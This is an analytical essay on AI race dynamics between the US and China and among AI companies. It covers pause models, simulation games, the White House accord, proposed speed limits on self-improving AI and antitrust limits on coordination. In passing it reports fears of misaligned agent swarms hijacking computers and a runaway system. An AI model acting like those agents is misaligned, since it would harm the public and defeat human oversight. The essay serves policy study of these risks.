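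| How bad a catastrophe is (*C*) | Two equally capable states | One state has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When *C* is 2 and one state is well ahead, the laggard races while the leader pauses. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 percent, if both pause, to 38 percent, which is worth the added danger because it has so little to lose. The leader still prefers to pause, since it has a 62 percent chance of winning anyway and doesn't want to add to the risk. Its pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 15 percent to almost 6 percent, though the probability would be zero if both paused. When *C* is 2, the leader pauses while the laggard races only if the leader would have at least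 about an 85 percent chance of winning if both paused. In a closer race, the leader would respond by racing too.

In the model, a joint pause is easier when a state still gains something from a rival's safe win. If it gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the thresholds for equally capable states fall to 0.8 and 5.9. The paper notes that this agrees with an earlier model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Greater uncertainty about the technology also helps, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the outcome. Doubling *σ* lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

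Information about the rival has a stronger effect. In the 88 percent case, the laggard will join a pause only if *C* is at least 3.6. But if both states knew the size of the gap and neither knew which of them was ahead, the same formulas imply that both would keep to a joint pause with *C* as low as 0.7. Armstrong and colleagues found the same effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a race is safest if teams don't know how they compare. This creates a problem for inspections, because an inspector who confirms that a country has paused may also learn how close it was to finishing. A good inspection system would have to report whether the country has paused and keep its progress secret.

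A more dangerous race can make a joint pause easier but pausing alone harder. If racing carries a 30 percent risk instead of 15, the threshold for a joint pause between equals falls to 0.6, but the threshold for pausing alone rises to 21. With a 5 percent risk, the thresholds are 2.9 and 5.2. Pausing alone gets harder because, in the model, a state gains speed with every point of safety it gives up, so a rival that takes more risk is also harder to beat.

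These figures may make a pause look better than it is, because in the model pausing removes all danger and always leads to safe superintelligence if the pausing state wins. A real pause might last for years without producing a reliable method of alignment. The paper acknowledges that the model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, with no elections, companies or competing ministries.

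The paper argues that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful, which would bring a moratorium closer. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts, so it has since become evidence against the paper's claim. Public concern may also have little effect on the officials who decide. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the model's terms, he thinks *C* is below the threshold.

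### Companies and governments in simulated races

The model leaves out how companies and governments influence each other. Role-playing games can explore this, though less rigorously. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society.

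The companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. As the race went on, US companies tended to form a bloc with the US government, and Chinese companies with the Chinese government. Joining such a bloc gives a company a powerful ally and makes its government less inclined to slow it down.

Cooperation was hard and usually top-down. In the United States, government and companies tended to form partnerships, while the players who ran China found it easier to nationalise. This fits the worked example, in which a government can gain more time for its companies than they can gain for themselves. But governments were slow and mostly reacted to events, and US elections disrupted long-term plans. Even when players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was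 common.

The games also suggest that national leads are fragile. Theft of models or the methods behind them was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time. In other games, one bloc was about to win, and the losing bloc used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

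These are the recollections of the three people who led the games, gathered by an independent interviewer in structured interviews, not a count of what happened in each game. The rules also build in rapid progress and a race, and the game is meant partly to teach players about catastrophic risk. So we can't use the 43 games to estimate how likely a war or a deception is. They are more useful for listing events that a plan for a domestic rule should be able to survive, such as a theft halfway through the pause or a change of president.

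After years of running the games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. In the two-state model, such a guarantee would reduce *W*, because a country that expects to keep its independence has less to fear from coming second.

### Are the two countries racing for the same prize?

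US officials give several reasons for speed. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan says whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Vice President Vance warned that a US pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Democrats such as Senator Schumer have also said falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Bessent gives a more immediate reason, that a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models already used in cyberattacks.

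In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list what someone has to believe to conclude that a country should race.

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, which means enough power to dominate the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another country is already racing or is likely to.

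They mainly doubt the second and fourth beliefs. They don't think the United States and China are racing to AGI yet, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach artificial superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, which is some evidence against their view. But a company's plan isn't necessarily its government's, and an observer who treats every Chinese company as an arm of the state will mistake commercial races for national ones.

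China's intentions may also depend on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the usual case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If a country's choice doesn't affect its rival's, racing is better whatever the rival does. But suppose China would be 90 percent likely to race if the United States did. Racing would then be worth 2.2 to the United States on average, and holding back would be worth more if China were less than about 27 percent likely to race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the 27 percent is illustrative. Still, a country can have prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and do worse on average by starting the race.

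Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a race to win. They see no finish line in AI comparable to the Moon landing, which ended the space race. They expect a country's lead to be temporary because its rival will soon erode it by copying. They also don't expect the first company to dominate the market, because users switch easily between models. They accept that the makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades, but they attribute those leads to factories and manufacturing skill that rivals can't easily copy.

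Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the United States is four months ahead when its AI systems make research four times as fast. In the four months before China reaches the same point, the United States would make 16 months' worth of progress at the old speed. They reply that China would soon enter the same cycle, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would limit the gains. They may be right, and the lead would still be four months on the calendar. But the gap in capability would be four times as large while it lasted, and the race has a finish line if the leader can use those months to do something its rival can never undo.

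It isn't clear what a decisive advantage would be. Arbel and Tokson point out that a country could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Even very advanced hacking might not disable China's nuclear weapons, because many of them aren't connected to networks. But fear of a decisive advantage could lead to war even if no one is sure that such an advantage is possible. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain one, they might attack first, and American leaders might do the same if they thought China was about to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that either country would start a war over this, since both have nuclear weapons and many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. The danger would grow if those policymakers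 came to see superintelligence as a real possibility.

The dispute affects how much a country stands to lose from a domestic rule. If AI is a continuing competition, a country that falls a month behind can catch up later, as companies have often done, and three months of compulsory testing is an ordinary regulatory burden. If there is a finish line, the sharper race in the worked example is the better guide, and a government will hesitate to give up even part of a four-month lead. Bessent's argument about cyberattacks falls between these views because it requires the United States to stay ahead but not to win. A rule that left the country with a two-month lead might be compatible with it.

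### The US–China dialogue

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of AI talks in the United States in September 2026, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements. The countries will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese announcement uses the term "AI".

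Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The incident channel would let each country alert the other directly when something serious happened. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, a quick call might stop one government from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack by the other.

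Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the meeting records this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Without a text, nobody can say what counts as a "major" action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody has defined which decisions people must make.

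Neither government has announced any limit on how fast its companies may develop AI. The US position on rules is also unclear. Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but at the summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". UDN reported that the two countries had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

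In the worked example, a shared testing requirement could give A and B more time to test their systems, which an incident channel would not. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries' dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments required three months of tests, A, B and their Chinese rival would all wait, and the four-month gap between the countries would stay the same. Each government would have to trust the other to enforce the requirement on its own companies. A rule about release would also leave companies free to use untested models internally, where a country that wanted to cheat could gain the most.

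## Does it follow that coordination must come first?

If A, B and their Chinese rival all waited three months, none would lose ground to the others, but each would still have to pay its safety staff, run its monitoring and accept any loss of performance. So even if competition keeps them from making their systems safe, the remedy depends on whether the obstacle is the delay or one of these other burdens.

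### Which kind of coordination relieves which cost?

In an earlier example, a developer with $12 billion in annual revenue faced either a one-off safety expense of $120 million or a two-month delay that cost it $780 million in lost customers. Splitting the research equally with two rivals would save it $80 million, while requiring its rivals to accept the same delay would save it $780 million.

For a start-up with $200 million in revenue, by contrast, sharing the research would save more than the delay would cost. Sharing would still save it $80 million, while the delay would cost it only $13 million if it lost customers at the same rate as the large developer.

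| Form of coordination | Cost it relieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Common limit on speed | Customers and lead lost through delay | Staff, computing power and lost performance |
| Common safety standard | Disadvantage from running costs and performance penalties | A company that meets the standard sooner still gets ahead |
| Audits | None directly, but they show whether rivals are paying too | The audits themselves cost money and time |
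| Shared safety research | Fixed costs, and some of the delay | Running costs, and no obligation to use the results |
| Fewer developers | Some of the pressure from delay, and fixed costs relative to revenue | The developers that remain still race |

Shared research makes safety cheaper, while a common rule leaves the cost unchanged but removes the competitive disadvantage of paying it. For example, if every company had to run monitoring that added 20 percent to its computing bill, none could undercut the others by leaving it out. A standard also rewards companies that find cheaper ways to meet it, unlike a fixed waiting period.

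*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways for AI companies to work together, including joint testing, reporting incidents to one another, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. Most of these make safety work cheaper or better, but only the agreement to pause would make rivals wait for one another.

### What people in the industry have asked for

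The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

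Their personal comments show that they agree on little else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow down, but it doesn't show how many would use it now.

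In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei does want companies to slow down now. One reason is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

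Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology with bacteria. He now believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, slowing down is worth more once alignment researchers have something useful to do with the time.

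He proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. According to the Associated Press, he thinks the easiest global agreement to reach would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He considers testing models before release harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. But the speed limit would reduce developers' delay cost the most, and the ban would hardly reduce it.

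### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight that each company promised to set up:

1. controls that monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems
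2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and mentions legislation only as something that may make sense "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

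The accord could spread good practices, but it does nothing about what a company loses by delaying. Suppose an auditor finds a fault that takes three months to fix. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but rivals don't have to wait.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan applies his model of the takeoff period to the accord and concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. Turning the accord's four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

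To see what audits might achieve by increasing safety work, Gan raises the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The companies respond by raising their share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. By his formulas, the takeoff period then shrinks from 18 months to about 16, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

The next table compares this with other rules. The figures of 46 and 16 percent are new calculations with Gan's formulas.

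| What the companies do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three companies race, with 5% for safety | 75% |
| Three companies race, with 25% for safety | 53.6% |
| 25% for safety, and capability research stays at 50% | 46% |
| 5% for safety, and a common speed limit adds 12 months | 47% |
| 25% for safety, and a common speed limit adds 12 months | 16% |
| Only two companies race, with 5% for safety | 53% |

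Faster racing by the companies cancels about a quarter of what the extra safety work would have achieved. In this model, coordination and alignment work reduce risk much more together than either does alone. A year's delay and a larger safety share each leave a risk of around 50 percent, but together they cut it to 16 percent, because researchers then learn about 1.6 times as fast and have longer to do it.

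The 53.6 percent figure depends on an implausible response, in which companies use 75 percent of their computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety, leaving none for customers. Gan's model allows this because it ignores the revenue companies earn during the race. A real company would probably keep some computing power for customers, so the extra safety work would achieve somewhat more.

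The conclusion that audits don't slow the race also follows from how Gan models them. His audits can change how much safety work a company does but can't stop a training run. A real auditor might find a fault so serious that the board halts the run. Even so, Gan identifies a real gap in the accord, since a company that halted a run would still fall behind its rivals.

Google, one of the signatories, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This fits Gan's conclusion but is a weak test of it, because Google may have trained some of those models before it signed.

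### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) called for a US law that would include speed limits. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei thinks self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

Two of his five principles concern pace. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. The agency could also block the training or release of a model above a certain capability level if its safety had not improved to match. The other three principles cover risk assessments, compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

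Such a wait slows research more when AI contributes more to it. If a new model would make researchers 20 percent faster, a 75-day wait means they lose 15 days' worth of work at their old speed. If it would make them 90 percent faster, they lose more than two months' worth. The limit therefore tightens automatically, as Amodei wants, when AI does more of the work of building its successors. Companies might try to avoid the limit by dividing a large improvement into several small ones, so that no single model counts as much more capable.

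### Could better alignment methods make restraint unnecessary?

Anthropic cut the extra computation for its filters from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent without any agreement among companies. If researchers could do the same for the other parts of the alignment tax, companies might face little competitive disadvantage for a common rule to reduce.

Gan's model suggests that better methods may not be enough. If safety research became twice as productive, the risk would fall from 75 to about 32 percent if companies kept to their old speed. But racing would also become less dangerous, so they would race faster, and the risk would be 44 percent. Under a common rule, the risk would be 3.5 percent.

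Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing gives more reason for hope, because faster safety research can end the race in it without an agreement. Better research makes each month of racing safer in Gan's model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it also reduces how much progress a company has to give up for safety. A method that shortens the safety work before a release is therefore a better substitute for coordination than one that only makes hasty releases less dangerous.

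### How much safety science does a rule need?

Governments can't require companies to make a model safe if nobody knows how to measure safety. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But he thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, and he suggests that companies adopt rough commitments early and revise them as they learn.

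Some rules need less science than others. A 75-day waiting period is easy to measure, although a regulator still has to decide which models it applies to. It is much harder to say how safe a model must be to be permitted a given level of capability, and Amodei proposes no values for those thresholds. A government could therefore begin with a waiting period and add safety thresholds once researchers know how to test for them. However, a simple waiting period delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

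### Would companies use the time for safety?

Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's September essay. But he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If that happened, companies would end the slowdown with more powerful models and might understand them no better.

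In Gan's model, even a common rule would not slow the race if safety researchers learned nothing from the delay.

Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei says he would use the time for alignment, *interpretability* (working out what happens inside a model), testing and more careful operations. That is a statement of intent, but his proposed waiting period would also change what companies can do. It exempts safety work, so for 60 to 90 days a company could use its best model for safety research but not to build the next one. The exemption would be hard to police because the same research can serve both purposes. For example, training on human feedback made models both more aligned and more useful.

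### Who benefits, and is it legal?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially since Anthropic is winning. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules written for companies with many lawyers let those companies shut out newcomers.

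This objection is stronger against expensive audits than against a speed limit. A $50 million audit would take 0.4 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $12 billion and 25 percent for one that earns $200 million. A waiting period for the most capable models doesn't affect a small company until it builds one, and it gives the company time to catch up. Amodei would apply his whole law only to frontier companies. That protects small firms from the expense, but it doesn't address Karpf's worry about who writes the rules.

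Companies that arrange a slowdown among themselves may also break US antitrust law. Felstead's concerns include agreements that restrict output, divide markets or reveal sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage companies from cooperating, so Felstead surveys possible legal protections and official guidance for safety work. Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. But plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

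Courts will probably tolerate some forms of coordination more than others. Gan notes that US guidance applies a *rule of reason* to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which means the authorities weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic is already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared standard for rating how serious a jailbreak is. An agreement to delay products looks much more like a restriction of output.

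So the coordination that companies can most safely arrange themselves mainly lowers fixed costs. Coordination that would remove delay costs probably needs a law, which is a problem for Schulman's preference for voluntary arrangements. There is also a practical reason to want a law. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the scientists who agreed on precautions for DNA research at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

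### Developers outside the rule

A slowdown gives everyone it doesn't cover a chance to catch up. Suppose the leading companies are four months ahead of developers who ignore the rule and keep their speed. The lead lasts for eight waits if each 75-day wait sets the leaders back 15 days, but it is gone by the end of the second if each sets them back more than two months. A waiting period that the leaders can easily absorb now could erase their lead when AI does most of the research, unless it covers the followers too.

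Amodei estimates that the US leads China by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and he wants to protect that lead with controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). But China's Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI development (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The measures that give the US room to slow down may therefore make it harder to extend the slowdown to China.

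### Three possible orders

Whether coordination must come first depends partly on the form of the tax. Governments can't require every company to use a filter that nobody has built, so a standard that evens out running costs has to follow at least some of the alignment research. A speed limit can come before the research, and has to if the research needs time that companies won't take on their own.

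The length of the delay matters too. In the first break-even example, a company would accept a delay of up to 4.2 months, so it would do two months of necessary safety work without a common rule. If the work took a year, either researchers would have to shorten it or somebody would have to make the rivals wait.

| Order | Size and form of the tax | Lead | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
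| Alignment first | Small, or mostly money that companies can afford | Long enough to cover the delay | Costs fall faster than the danger grows |
| Coordination first | A long delay that research can't shorten in time | Close rivals | Governments can define and check a simple rule, and the rule covers the rivals that matter |
| Both at once | Uncertain, or a delay that research could shorten but not eliminate | Short, or likely to shrink | A rule takes a long time to prepare |

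People who disagree about whether coordination must come first often also disagree about how long the safety work will take. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to assume that careful operations and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. If they can, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model might be enough, and companies could do most of the alignment work while they continue to compete. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, the delay could be far longer than any company would accept alone, and the case for coordinating first is much stronger.

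Since nobody knows which of them is right, how long a rule takes to prepare matters. Suppose governments need 18 months to agree on a speed limit, and researchers need 12 months to find out whether they can reduce a year of safety work to four months. If governments wait for the answer and it is no, the limit arrives after 30 months, rather than the 18 it would take if they started immediately. If they start immediately and the answer is yes, they will have wasted some effort on negotiations, but they don't have to use the limit.

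This is a good argument for what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* requested, including those who doubt that anyone should slow down. Preparing a speed limit requires much less sacrifice than imposing one, and researchers can keep working on alignment while governments negotiate. But the preparation would come too late if, before the limit was ready, companies passed the level of capability they could safely manage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that have already gone too far will pause only if safety research can catch up quickly.
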